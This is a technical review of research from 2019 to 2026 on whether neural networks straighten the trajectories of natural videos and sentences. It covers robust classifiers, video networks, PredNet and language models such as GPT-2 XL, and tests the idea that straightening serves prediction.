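The experiments also don't show whether people use the straighter trajectories to predict, because the observers compared pairs of frames and never had to say what would come next. Their judgments show that linear extrapolation would work better in the perceptual space than in pixels, but the brain could predict by some other means. Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli called for experiments that measure how well people forecast the next frames of a clip. They also pointed out that if the visual system learns to straighten whatever it sees often, long exposure to an artificial sequence should make that sequence's perceptual trajectory straighter. Testing this would help distinguish a system that adapts in order to straighten from one that straightens as a side effect of filters it needs anyway.

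## 2019 to 2026: which image and video networks straighten natural videos

Networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs mostly fail to straighten natural videos. Since 2019, researchers have found straightening in classifiers trained to withstand small disturbances of their input and in video networks that combine neighbouring frames. Neither kind of network is trained to predict what comes next, which casts some doubt on the idea that straightening serves prediction.

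### Standard image classifiers

In 2019 Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli ran the clips from their human experiments through AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. AlexNet made the natural clips more curved than their pixels, although the untangling account of object recognition had given them some reason to expect straightening. Two versions of the 19-layer VGG, a 152-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, all newer than AlexNet, also made the clips more curved. These newer networks leave the correct label out of their five best guesses for 6 to 9% of test photographs, compared with 21% for AlexNet, so better recognition did not bring straighter trajectories.

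Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli attribute the failure to the training task, because the architecture is probably not the obstacle. A deep network should be able to approximate the 2019 model of early vision, which does straighten the clips. A classifier learns from single photographs and only needs to give the frames of a video the same label. The frames' representations can follow a curved path within the region of activation space for that label without changing the classification.

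### Classifiers trained on disturbed images

A classifier can nevertheless straighten videos without ever training on one. Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. They measured ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, layer by layer on 11 of the 2019 clips. Some copies had standard training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with varying amounts of augmentation (random cropping, recolouring and similar changes). One had self-supervised training, which uses no labels and rewards the network for giving similar outputs to two altered versions of a photograph. The remaining copies learned to classify images with a disturbance δ added, by minimising

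L(θ, x + δ, y)

where x is the image, y its label, θ the network's weights and L the classification error. In noise training, δ is random Gaussian noise. In adversarial training, δ is the change that raises the error most among all changes up to a size ε. The algorithm looks for it by taking repeated small steps in the direction that raises the error, and it shrinks the change whenever it exceeds the limit. The limit can apply to the length of δ as a vector (the L2 norm) or to the largest change in any single pixel value (the L∞ norm).

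In most of the networks, curvature falls in the first few layers and then rises again. In the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks, the reduction lasts into the later layers, and the largest reduction is close to the 30 degrees of straightening in human perception. Toosi and Issa also list an average change in curvature and a score from a frame-rebuilding test for each network and clip. The last two columns below show the averages of those figures over the 11 clips.

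| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Curvature change from pixels | Similarity of rebuilt frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4% | +4° | 0.28 |
| Extensive augmentation | 75.3% | +5° | 0.26 |
| No augmentation | 64.4% | +4° | 0.27 |
| Self-supervised | 70.2% | +7° | 0.29 |
| Noise, level 0.25 | 39.4% | −8° | 0.42 |
| Noise, level 0.5 | 23.8% | −14° | 0.44 |
| Noise, level 1 | 10.6% | −20° | 0.45 |
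| Adversarial, L2 limit 3 | 58.5% | −16° | 0.58 |
| Adversarial, L∞ limit 4 | 62.8% | −9° | 0.53 |
| Adversarial, L∞ limit 8 | 48.3% | −12° | 0.58 |

Straightening comes with lower accuracy. The adversarially trained network with an L2 limit of 3 classifies 58.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 75.4% for the standard network, and the straightest network classifies about 10% correctly. But poor accuracy does not by itself produce straightening. The network trained without augmentation is about as accurate as the adversarially trained network with an L∞ limit of 4, yet its trajectories are as curved as the standard network's.

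Individual clips vary widely around these averages. The standard network lowers the curvature of leaves in the wind by 59 degrees and raises that of prairie grass by 50, so the claim that standard classifiers do not straighten holds only on average. The network with an L2 limit of 3 gives a lower curvature than the standard one on all 11 clips, by 8 to 36 degrees, but leaves three of them more curved than their pixels. It also ranks some clips differently from macaque V1, which straightened prairie grass more than a smiling face. The network raises the curvature of the grass by 30 degrees and lowers that of the smile by 25. With so few clips, the comparison between training methods is more reliable than any single figure relative to pixels.

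Toosi and Issa used the frame-rebuilding test to check whether the straighter trajectories are useful. If a clip follows a straight line at a steady pace in activation space, evenly spaced points on the line between the activations of its first and last frames should match the activations of the frames in between. They searched for images that produce these interpolated activations and compared them with the true frames using structural similarity, a score based on local brightness, contrast and pattern that equals 1 for identical images. The standard network gave blurry frames, much like a plain fade between the first and last frames. The adversarially trained networks scored about twice as high as the standard network.

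That result is weaker evidence about curvature than it looks, because the score also depends on how well the search can turn activations back into images. The network with an L2 limit of 3 scores 0.76 on the water clip, which it makes more curved than it is in pixels, but only 0.35 on the leaves clip, which it straightens most. Filling in frames is also easier than prediction, because the method is given the last frame.

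Toosi and Issa compared the networks with macaque recordings using Brain-Score, a public benchmark that measures how much of the variation in neurons' responses a network's activations can explain. The robust networks explained V1 responses better than the others did. Across all the networks, layers that straightened the clips more also tended to explain the responses better, and the layers that explained them best straightened the clips by about 10 degrees, the same amount as in anesthetized macaques.

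The agreement in degrees is loose. The V1 figure comes from small samples of neurons and was lower in awake monkeys, while the network figure covers every unit in a layer. Depth could also explain part of the correlation, since curvature tends to dip in early layers, which also tend to resemble V1. Among the noise-trained networks, the one trained at the middle noise level matched V1 best, even though it was not the straightest. Toosi and Issa connect this with trajectory size, measured as the radius of the smallest sphere that holds all the frames. Of the three noise levels, the middle one kept trajectories largest relative to the standard network. The robust networks matched higher visual areas less well, which Toosi and Issa attribute partly to the networks' poorer object recognition.

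### Which kinds of robustness straighten

Harrington and colleagues found the same effect of adversarial training in a much wider range of networks, using all 12 of the 2019 clips. They focused on the last layer before classification, which engineers usually reuse for other tasks. In that layer, the standard classifiers' trajectories were more curved than the pixel trajectories. Every adversarially trained network had straighter trajectories than its standard counterpart, and most had straighter trajectories than the pixels. The difference in curvature between a standard and a robust ResNet-50 remained when they kept only the first 2, 5, 10 or 100 principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most).

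When networks were trained on attacks with an L∞ limit, stronger attacks gave straighter trajectories. Training with an L2 limit gave the straightest trajectories, but the strength of the attack hardly mattered. Harrington and colleagues suggest that L2 training may do better because it allows larger values of ε, but the two limits are on different scales. An ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 change of size 3 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 0.008, or 2 of 255 brightness levels. An L∞ limit of 4 levels permits changes with an L2 length of up to 6.1, about twice as long, but in Toosi and Issa's figures, training with that limit straightens trajectories less. The shape of the permitted changes therefore seems to matter as well as their size.

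Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the networks that reduced curvature most were also the most accurate under adversarial attacks from AutoAttack, a standard testing toolbox. But networks that were more accurate on ordinary test images straightened less.

Other forms of robustness did not have this effect. Harrington and colleagues tested three of the top five networks on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, and none reduced curvature. Networks modified to tolerate small shifts of the image were only slightly straighter than standard ones and still more curved than the pixels. Tolerance to small shifts was therefore not enough to produce straightening in these networks, which is relevant to the suggestion that straightening in human vision is a by-product of such tolerance.

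The corruption result seems at odds with Toosi and Issa's noise-trained networks, which do straighten. The most likely reason is that a network can score well on corrupted images without training on very noisy ones. The benchmark's networks are transformers that rely on other methods, such as learning to fill in masked parts of an image.

VOneNet separates robustness from adversarial training more clearly, because it withstands attacks better than a standard network despite having no adversarial training. It puts a fixed model of V1 in front of an ordinary trained network. Harrington and colleagues found that curvature falls within the V1 stage, then jumps far above the pixel baseline where the model adds random noise to imitate neural variability. Setting the noise to zero lowered the later curvature but did not prevent the rise. Toosi and Issa put the same front end before a ResNet-50 and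 also found straightening only in the front end. Harrington and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, not the robustness it brings, straightens trajectories. They also measured two models built entirely from fixed filters, the 2019 model of early vision and a model of peripheral vision, and found that trajectories grew straighter at each stage of both. A V1-like front end therefore straightens trajectories, but the ordinary trained layers after it undo the effect.

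### Why robust training might straighten

Both groups start from an earlier finding that one can reconstruct recognisable images from the activations of adversarially trained networks. Toosi and Issa reasoned that if a straight line between two activations corresponds to a smooth change from one image to the other, natural videos might lie close to such lines. Harrington and colleagues suggest that adversarial training stands out because it produces features closer to those people find meaningful. Neither explanation shows why the angles between steps should shrink, and Toosi and Issa acknowledge that the connection is not obvious. They also tested whether straightening depends on how far apart a clip's frames are in pixel space, since training might smooth out changes up to the size of the disturbances added to the training images. Clips with closer frames straightened slightly more under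 noise training, but under adversarial training the relation was absent or reversed.

The noise formula from the first section suggests a more mechanical explanation. Successive frames differ by a steady change plus jitter, such as the flicker of grass or water. A standard classifier can react strongly to tiny changes in pixels, which is why adversarial attacks work. If it amplifies the jitter more than the steady change, the angles between successive steps grow. Training on perturbed images discourages this amplification. With jitter of variance N and steady steps of length s, reducing N from 2s² to s²/2 lowers the curvature from 102 to 76 degrees without changing the underlying path.

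This account fits the steady gain in straightness as training noise increases and the jump in curvature where VOneNet adds its own noise. It is incomplete, because robust networks also increase the curvature of artificial sequences, as human vision does, and a linear fade contains no jitter to amplify or suppress. Nobody has yet measured how much of the straightening in robust networks comes from reduced jitter and how much from a straighter underlying path.

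Harrington and colleagues also looked for a practical benefit on VGGSound, a large collection of labelled video clips unlike the photographs in the networks' training data. For each clip, they measured how much the probability of the correct label varied from frame to frame. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had both lower curvature and steadier probabilities than a standard one. But lower confidence could produce some of this steadiness. A probability that swings between 0.4 and 0.8 varies four times as much as one that swings between 0.1 and 0.2, although both double.

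### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, with each layer passing information between patches. Harrington and colleagues found that the curvature of ViT-Base, a common design, was above the pixel baseline at every layer, although vision transformers resist adversarial attacks better than standard convolutional networks, which might suggest they would be straighter. A version trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, was straighter than the supervised one but still more curved than the pixels.

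Among transformers without adversarial training, only CrossViT straightened natural videos, and only in part of the network. CrossViT splits into two branches partway through. Curvature falls below the pixel baseline in one branch and rises above it in the other, and the output is more curved than the pixels once the branches recombine. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the straighter branch benefits from processing the image at several scales, as V1 does. In an adversarially trained CrossViT, the representations became progressively straighter with depth. Transformers can therefore straighten videos even when they process one frame at a time, and training matters more than architecture, as it does for convolutional networks.

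### Why segmentation and frame prediction do not straighten

Adversarial training straightened videos much less in networks trained for other tasks. Harrington and colleagues tested 12 segmentation networks, which assign an object class to every pixel. The networks covered two architectures, two datasets, and three forms of training, one standard and two adversarial. All 12 produced trajectories that were more curved than those in pixel space, and the trajectories of the adversarially trained networks were only slightly straighter than the rest.

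Their explanation is that the task determines whether straightness helps. An object classifier should give a stable answer while an object stays in view. A segmentation map has to move with the object, so its trajectory bends sharply, like that of the moving dot in the previous section.

Straight trajectories should help frame prediction more than any other task, which makes it the harder case for the straightening hypothesis. Harrington and colleagues measured three pretrained versions of PredNet, a 2016 network based on predictive coding that learns to predict the next frame of driving videos. Curvature rose in the first block, fell through the following ones and ended close to the pixel baseline. The version trained to predict several frames ahead was barely straighter. The networks straightened driving videos like those in their training data slightly better, but curvature followed the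 same pattern across blocks.

Classifiers therefore straighten videos without being trained to predict future frames, while PredNet, which is trained only to predict them, does not. Harrington and colleagues point out that a perfect frame predictor outputs the same video it receives, so its output must be exactly as curved as its input. This argument is correct but applies only to the output layer, whereas the straightening hypothesis is about the inner layers, where a straight path would make prediction easy. PredNet straightens videos little in those layers either.

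Harrington and colleagues also trained PredNet with a penalty on curvature in one of its inner layers. The penalty straightened the inner layers but raised the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.00687 to 0.00976, still well below the 0.02122 from copying the previous frame. PredNet can evidently forecast without straight trajectories, since it carries a memory from frame to frame and computes nonlinearly, which lets it follow a path that bends in a regular way. Training networks explicitly to straighten has given better results in other studies, including Niu, Savin and Simoncelli's *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (2024) and *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026).

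PredNet is only one design, and more recent predictors behave differently. *LeWorldModel* predicts its own next internal vector instead of the next image. On PushT, a simulated task of pushing an object into place, its trajectories grew straighter during training, although no term in its objective rewarded this. They ended up straighter than the trajectories of PLDM, a similar model whose objective rewards small changes between successive vectors. Small changes and straight paths are different goals, as the comparison with slow feature analysis showed.

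The contrast with PredNet could come from what each network predicts. PredNet predicts the video's frames, which are fixed, so it has to reproduce whatever curvature they have. LeWorldModel predicts its own encodings of the frames, so it can reduce its error either by forecasting better or by making the encodings easier to forecast, for example by straightening their paths. The paper suggests a compatible explanation, which is that a second term in the objective controls how the vectors spread out at each time step but does not constrain their arrangement over time. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) applies that second term within smaller subspaces and reports even straighter paths on PushT and a second simulated task.

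*SkyJEPA* (2026), which builds predictive models for quadrotor drones, complicates the explanation. Its model that predicts its own internal vectors scored about 0.75 on a straightness scale where higher is straighter. A model trained to reconstruct its input scored about 0.95, and both were far straighter than a baseline that makes predictions without an internal representation of this kind. Reconstruction ties a model to a fixed target, so a fixed target does not always prevent straight paths. However, these scores describe sequences that the models generated, and a model can generate smooth sequences without encoding real observations smoothly. None of the three papers reports a comparison with the input trajectory, so they show that paths are straighter than in rival models, but not that they are straighter than in pixels.

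### Video networks and local temporal integration

Most of the networks discussed so far process each frame separately. Toosi and Issa included two ResNets trained to recognise actions in video clips, which combine frames, and found small but measurable straightening. In *Straightening of Natural Visual Sequences in Video DNNs*, Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen (2025) tested 19 networks of this type, 13 convolutional networks and 6 transformers, all trained to classify actions. They measured early, middle and late layers on 1,102 three-second videos.

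Only one network straightened natural videos in its early layers, and none did in the middle layers. Several convolutional networks straightened them in the late layers, but no transformer did. Curvature in the typical convolutional network stays above the pixel baseline through the early and middle layers and drops below it at the end, nearly the reverse of standard image classifiers, where curvature dips early. Several of the convolutional networks that straightened late use three-dimensional convolutions, whose filters span a few neighbouring frames as well as a patch of the image. Networks that process frames separately and only pool the results did not straighten.

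To find out why transformers differ, Zonneveld and colleagues shuffled each layer's activations in time and measured curvature again. If the activations change gradually over time, shuffling should raise the curvature. Shuffling raised it in every layer of the convolutional networks and in transformers whose attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, reaches only nearby positions. It did not raise curvature in TimeSformer or in the late layers of UniFormer, where attention spans the whole clip. When attention links every time step to every other, neighbouring activations need not resemble each other. But the transformers with local attention did not straighten either, so Zonneveld and colleagues conclude that gradual change is necessary but not sufficient for straightening.

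The human and monkey experiments ruled out blending, but it could produce the same pattern in a video network, which combines frames by design. Averaging neighbouring inputs once, twice and three times lowers the curvature of independent random points to 90, 76 and 66 degrees, so a stack of local filters could straighten almost any sequence, natural or not. The shuffling test doesn't rule out blending, because it rearranges the activations after any blending has happened.

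In a follow-up, *Straightening of natural videos through local temporal integration*, Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen (2026) added untrained networks to the comparison and reported that straightening results from training. The architecture alone is therefore not enough. But training could straighten videos by teaching the filters to average over time, which untrained filters don't do because their weights are random. Testing the networks on shuffled frames, or on the artificial sequences from the human experiments, would help test this explanation. Toosi and Issa measured artificial sequences in their two action-recognition networks and found that curvature rose less than in the robust image classifiers, as one would expect if averaging contributes to the effect.

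### Recent self-supervised image encoders

Some of the newest measurements are of encoders that process single frames and learn without labels. In *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision transformer called CroBo to compress an image into one vector. A second network uses that vector to reconstruct a crop of the image with 90% of its patches hidden. On the first 50 frames of natural videos from DAVIS, CroBo's average curvature was 75.4 degrees, compared with 103.3 for DINOv2, a widely used successor to DINO. This 28-degree difference is large, but without the curvature of the videos in pixel space, we can't tell whether either encoder straightens them.

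CroBo also produces relatively straight paths without being trained to predict later frames; its training uses pairs of crops from the same frame. Lee and colleagues explain the straightness by the vector's need to record where things are as well as what they are, which agrees with the example of the moving dot. Classification depends less on position. Straighter paths improve linear extrapolation only to a limited extent. With steps of equal length, repeating the last step misses by 1.22 step lengths at 75 degrees and 1.57 at 103 degrees, while predicting no change misses by 1.

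Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, compared trajectories for physically plausible and implausible videos instead of comparing layers with pixels. They used pairs of computer-generated clips that differed in, for example, whether a collision conserved momentum. They tested DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, VOneNet and CORnet-S, a convolutional network modelled on the visual cortex. The implausible clips produced more curved trajectories on average in all 57 layers tested across the four networks. So even networks that curve natural videos relative to pixels can be sensitive to whether a sequence is natural.

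The differences are small. In the layers that Internò and colleagues selected, the mean angle rose from 102 to 105 degrees in DINOv3, from 91 to 98 in CORnet-S and from 116 to 117 in VOneNet. Their detector of implausible clips picks the right clip from a pair 98.3% of the time on one benchmark, but it uses measures other than mean curvature. For each network they chose the measure that worked best on separate validation clips: the variability of the angles for the two DINO models, the variability of the step lengths for CORnet-S, and the average squared change between successive steps for VOneNet.

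## 2023: language models straighten sentences in their middle layers

Language models are trained to predict the next token, so they are a more natural test of the straightening hypothesis than image classifiers. At NeurIPS 2023, Hosseini and Fedorenko reported that sentence trajectories in GPT-2 XL become straighter from the first layer to the middle layers, and that an untrained copy of the network shows no such change. The effect is larger in bigger models and in more predictable sentences. However, even the straightest trajectories turn by well over 90 degrees per token on average, so the model probably does not predict by extending them in a straight line.

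### From frames to tokens

Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli had blamed AlexNet's failure to straighten videos on its being trained to classify single photographs. If straightening helps prediction, it should appear in a network trained only to predict, such as GPT-2. At each position in a text, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that follows.

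Language model activations also lack the measurement noise that was the main problem in the human and monkey experiments, so Hosseini and Fedorenko could treat tokens as frames and compute the angles directly.

They proposed that the network predicts the next word by predicting its own next internal state. After the network processes "The quick brown", a middle layer holds three points, one for each word. If the trajectory through them is nearly straight, later layers could estimate where the fourth point will fall and translate that position into probabilities for the next word. On this account, training should lower curvature towards the middle of the network. Curvature could rise again near the output, where the vectors have to correspond to particular words, because successive words don't form a smooth sequence.

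The test sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of text from books, newspapers and websites. Hosseini and Fedorenko kept sentences of 6 to 19 words with common nouns and removed abbreviations and capitalised words, which left 8,408 sentences. They report most of their effect sizes only in plots, so these can be read only approximately.

### Curvature across the layers of GPT-2 XL

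In the first layer, the average sentence has a curvature of about 120 degrees, so by this measure its path is no smoother than one through independent random points. Hosseini and Fedorenko checked the value for random points by simulating 8,408 trajectories of 6 to 19 points in 1,600 dimensions, which had an average curvature of 119.99 degrees.

Curvature then falls gradually until the middle layers. On their conference poster, Hosseini and Fedorenko put the average fall at about 8 degrees, which means a typical curvature of about 112 degrees. In the plots of individual sentences, the largest falls are roughly 20 degrees. Nearly all sentences follow this pattern up to the middle of the network. After that, some stay about as straight as they were, and others return towards their first-layer curvature.

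The untrained GPT-2 XL showed no systematic change in curvature across its layers. Because averaging could hide falls in some sentences, Hosseini and Fedorenko also picked the 300 sentences with the largest fall in each network. Even with this selection, which makes any effect in the untrained network easier to see, the trained and untrained results separate clearly after layer 10. The architecture alone is therefore not enough to produce the fall.

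They also disabled parts of the trained network, one layer at a time. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token's vector separately. Disabling the attention weights in an early layer, such as layer 5, reduced straightening in later layers, while disabling the feed-forward module made little difference. Straightening therefore depends on how early layers combine tokens.

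The pattern was the same for a second set of 8,408 passages from web pages, and the supplement shows a similar fall in curvature in three other next-word predictors. Hosseini and colleagues later found middle-layer straightening in the much larger Gemma-2-27B, with less straightening when the text was random.

### Model size and training data

The second experiment compared five models of the GPT-2 family, from DistilGPT2 with 82 million parameters to GPT-2 XL with 1,558 million. In all five, curvature fell from the early layers to deeper ones, and it fell further in the larger models. The fall grows roughly logarithmically with model size, so each doubling of the parameter count adds about the same number of degrees. The largest average fall in the plot is less than 14 degrees.

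The number of layers in these models rises from 6 to 48 along with the number of parameters, so the larger networks also have more stages in which to reshape a trajectory. Comparing five models from one family can't separate the effect of parameter count from the effect of depth.

Hosseini and Fedorenko better isolated the effect of training data by training a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They stopped each run when the model predicted held-out text best. The model trained on 1 million words hardly straightened its trajectories, while those trained on 10 million and 100 million words straightened them progressively more. The largest fall in curvature also occurred deeper in the network as the training set grew.

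The model trained on 1 billion words showed no larger fall in curvature from the first layer to the straightest layer than the one trained on 100 million. Hosseini and Fedorenko note that absolute curvature continued to decrease, so this levelling-off depends on the baseline. The baseline is the first layer, which already includes a round of attention, so training can straighten trajectories there too. If curvature drops by 2 degrees in both the first layer and the straightest layer, the difference between them stays the same even though trajectories are straighter in both.

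From these results, Hosseini and Fedorenko hypothesise that greater straightening makes larger and better-trained models predict better. The data are equally consistent with straightening being a by-product of better prediction, because more parameters and more text improve a model in many ways at once and straightening would increase with scale in either case. King and colleagues later tracked the fall in curvature through the training of a single model, Pythia-2.8B, and also tried to change curvature directly.

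### Text that the model generates

If the model predicts by extending its trajectories, text it generates should follow straighter trajectories than text written by people, who choose their words for other reasons as well. Hosseini and Fedorenko call comparing the two perhaps the most direct test of the hypothesis. They took 5,815 sentences with at least 10 tokens, gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of each, and had it add seven more by greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token. They compared each result with the first 10 tokens of the original sentence.

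The two versions have similar curvature in the first few layers. From about layer 7 onwards the generated text is straighter, and the gap is widest near layer 20, at a few degrees at most in the plot. This slightly understates the difference between the continuations themselves, because the first of the eight angles in a 10-token trajectory involves only the three tokens that both versions share.

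Greedy decoding is an awkward choice for this test. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) note in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* that language models produce bland text or get stuck in loops when generation aims only at next-word prediction. Hosseini and Fedorenko's printed example has this problem. After "He is a", the human text continues "young pup and will learn over", while the model continues "very good player, he is a", which ends by repeating the prompt.

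Repeating a phrase could straighten a trajectory only by changing how the model represents tokens in context. Each angle depends on three neighbouring points, and when a phrase of three or more different tokens repeats, any three neighbours are still different tokens. If each vector depended only on its own token, the expected angle would therefore remain 120 degrees, or rise to 180 degrees for a repeating loop of two tokens.

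The supplement gives a better reason to doubt that loops explain the result. For 1,573 sentences, Hosseini and Fedorenko compared greedy decoding with beam search, which looks for the whole continuation with the highest probability, and with random sampling from the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Random sampling is much less likely to fall into a loop, yet they report that the finding holds for all three methods and for continuations of 14 tokens as well as 7.

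But all three methods favour tokens the model gives a high probability, and human writers often use words outside the model's top 20. The generated text is therefore more predictable to the model than the human text. If trajectories are straighter for predictable text of any origin, the third experiment adds little to the fourth, which tests that relation in human sentences. Comparing generated and human continuations of equal probability under the model would show whether the generated ones still have straighter trajectories.

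The absolute angles also conflict with the claim that the model generates text by extending its trajectory. If it did so literally, each step would point in nearly the same direction as the last, and the angles would be close to zero. In the supplement's plots, the average angle for generated text is roughly 108 degrees or more in every layer.

### Curvature and surprisal

The fourth experiment asks whether sentences with more predictable words follow straighter trajectories. Hosseini and Fedorenko used 3-gram surprisal, which depends only on the two preceding words:

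surprisal = −log₂ P(word | two preceding words)

A word that follows a given pair of words one time in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The study averaged surprisal over the words in each of the 8,408 sentences and correlated that average with the sentence's average curvature at each layer.

In the untrained network, the correlation between surprisal and curvature was near zero at every layer except the first. In the trained network, it rose from the early layers to a peak of roughly 0.2 near layer 20, close to where the trajectories are straightest. As the hypothesis predicts, less predictable sentences had more curved trajectories. A correlation of 0.2 means that surprisal accounts for about 4% of the variation in curvature between sentences. Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of the correlation here, because with this many sentences even a correlation of 0.03 is significant.

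A second measure of surprisal, from a grammar parser, gave a similar pattern. Word frequency gave a weaker one, so rare words alone don't explain the relation. However, 3-gram surprisal measures how common a sequence of words is in English, not how uncertain GPT-2 XL was. The model can use the whole sentence so far, so it may easily predict a word that would be surprising given only the previous two. King and colleagues later replaced 3-gram surprisal with the model's own next-token entropy.

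### Angles above 90 degrees

The argument for straightening depends on linear extrapolation, so the absolute angles matter as much as how much they decrease. In the scatter plots of curvature against surprisal, the average curvature of sentences ranges from roughly 110 to 130 degrees at layer 1 and from roughly 100 to 120 degrees at layer 20. No sentence's average comes near 90 degrees, even at layer 20, which is one of the straightest layers.

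In a sentence that straightens more than most, curvature might fall from 120 to 105 degrees. If the steps have equal length, the error from predicting that the next step repeats the last one falls from 1.73 to 1.59 step lengths. Predicting no change is still more accurate, with an error of 1 step length.

Two later studies tested linear extrapolation directly and also found that it works poorly. *Semantic Step Prediction* (Yuan, 2026) studied 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The points were a model's vectors at the boundaries between reasoning steps, so they were much further apart than neighbouring tokens. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, the average cosine between successive displacements from one point to the next was −0.27, or an angle of about 106 degrees. Predicting each vector by repeating the last displacement gave a squared error equal to 96%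 of that vector's squared length. If the displacements had been equal in length, predicting no change would have given about 38%.

Yuan also passed the extrapolated vectors through the model's output stage to see whether they at least led to the right word. In a sample of 200 solutions, the extrapolated vector and the true one gave the same most probable token 19% of the time.

Barenholtz tested, word by word, whether extrapolation matches the model's own predictions. If a model predicted by extrapolating, it should give a low probability to words that land far from the extrapolated point. In the middle layer of the smallest GPT-2, the correlation between the extrapolation error and the model's surprisal was only 0.044. Two Pythia models gave 0.046 and 0.047. Barenholtz concludes that the model recomputes its prediction from the full context at every word and does not use the trajectory's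 direction.

The correlation is not enough to support that conclusion. The error is a distance across the whole activation space, and much of it may reflect features of a word unrelated to how predictable it was. The result is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which the model extends a line through the last few points of the full trajectory.

### Extrapolation from more points or in fewer dimensions

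The best defence of the hypothesis is that the model could extrapolate from several steps, and in only some dimensions. A token's vector has to encode the token's identity, its part of speech and much else that changes abruptly from word to word, but the part that matters for prediction could still follow a nearly straight path.

A small straight component is enough to produce the observed angles. The formula for a noisy straight line in the first section shows this. If steady motion provides a fraction f of each step's squared length, the formula becomes

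cos c = −1/2 + 3f/2

An angle of 112 degrees requires f = 1/12, and 105 degrees requires about 1/6. The average trajectory in GPT-2 XL could therefore contain a straight path that makes up only a twelfth of the squared length of each step. A later layer that read out only this path could extrapolate it without error.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that activations divide in this way. They trained a tool that splits each activation vector of Gemma-2-2B into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. In plots of short stories, the predictable part traced a smooth curve that stayed in one region for the length of an event, while the new part was irregular. They connect the smooth curve with straightening. However, the plotting method bends the space to fit it into three dimensions, so the plots can't show whether the path is straight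 in the original space.

In the same study, Lubana and colleagues found that a weighted combination of the 500 preceding vectors can reproduce up to 80% of the variance of the current one. This is much more than two points could provide, but it is a fit rather than a forecast because the weights are chosen using the current vector. Some of the match is also automatic with 500 adjustable weights. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, 500 random vectors would reproduce about 25% of the variance of any other random vector. A version of their tool that rebuilt each vector using only the predictable part explained 29% to 40% of the variance, depending on the kind of text.

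King and colleagues found separate support for the idea of a subspace. Altering curvature changed the model's uncertainty only when they moved points along directions the trajectory had recently followed.

Measuring curvature between more widely spaced tokens would test for a hidden straight component, because steady motion adds up over several tokens and independent variation does not. If the 112 degrees in GPT-2 XL came from steady motion, keeping only every third token would lower the angle to about 80 degrees. If it came from a short-lived resemblance between neighbouring tokens, the angle would rise towards 120. Hosseini and Fedorenko don't report curvature at wider spacings. Xu and colleagues do for WavLM, a network trained on recorded speech, and they find that wider spacing raises the curvature in every layer. A noisy straight line would give the opposite result, although sounds sampled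 many times a second may behave differently from words.

### Slowly changing context

Hosseini and Fedorenko raise another possible explanation for the straightening besides next-state prediction. Predicting a word often depends on information that stays the same for a while, such as the subject of the sentence or the phrase in progress. A model that tracks this information will have vectors that change more slowly from token to token, which can straighten the trajectory even if nothing in the network extrapolates it.

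Xu and colleagues have since worked out how large this effect can be in the simplest case. They consider a point that keeps a fraction φ of its current position at each step and adds a random displacement:

x_(k+1) = φ x_k + random displacement

Positions are measured from the average point, and φ, between 0 and 1, sets how persistent the process is. The squared length of a step is proportional to 2(1 − φ), and the dot product of neighbouring steps to −(1 − φ)². Dividing one by the other gives

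cos c = −(1 − φ)/2

With φ = 0, the points are independent and the angle is 120 degrees. As φ approaches 1, the process becomes a random walk and the angle approaches 90 degrees. Persistence of this kind can therefore produce only angles between 90 and 120 degrees, and the averages in GPT-2 XL all lie in that range. A φ of only 0.25 gives a curvature of 112 degrees.

The best forecast for this process is φ times the current position, which moves the point towards the average. The process has no direction to extrapolate. The table compares the typical errors of four forecasts, in units of a point's typical distance from the average.

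| φ | Curvature | Repeat the last step | Predict no change | Predict the average point | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120° | 2.45 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 112° | 2.03 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.48 | 105° | 1.62 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Straighter trajectories are more predictable in this process too, even though repeating the last step is the worst of the four methods in every row. One would therefore expect a link between low curvature and good prediction, such as the one in the surprisal experiment, even if the model never extrapolates.

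The word "slowly" needs some care, because context that changes very slowly has almost no effect on curvature. Write r₁ for the correlation between the vectors of neighbouring tokens and r₂ for the correlation between tokens two apart. For any process whose statistics stay the same along the text,

cos c = −1/2 + (r₁ − r₂) / (2(1 − r₁))

A component that stays constant throughout a sentence raises r₁ and r₂ equally, so it leaves the angle at 120 degrees. It cancels for the same reason that shifting the whole trajectory doesn't change its curvature. Suppose half the variance of the vectors comes from the topic, which has a correlation of 0.99 from one token to the next, and the other half is independent at each token. The curvature is then 119.7 degrees. If the first half has a correlation of 0.5 instead, the curvature is 114.6 degrees. The context that could explain the results in GPT-2 XL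 must therefore last for a few tokens, like a phrase, rather than a whole passage.

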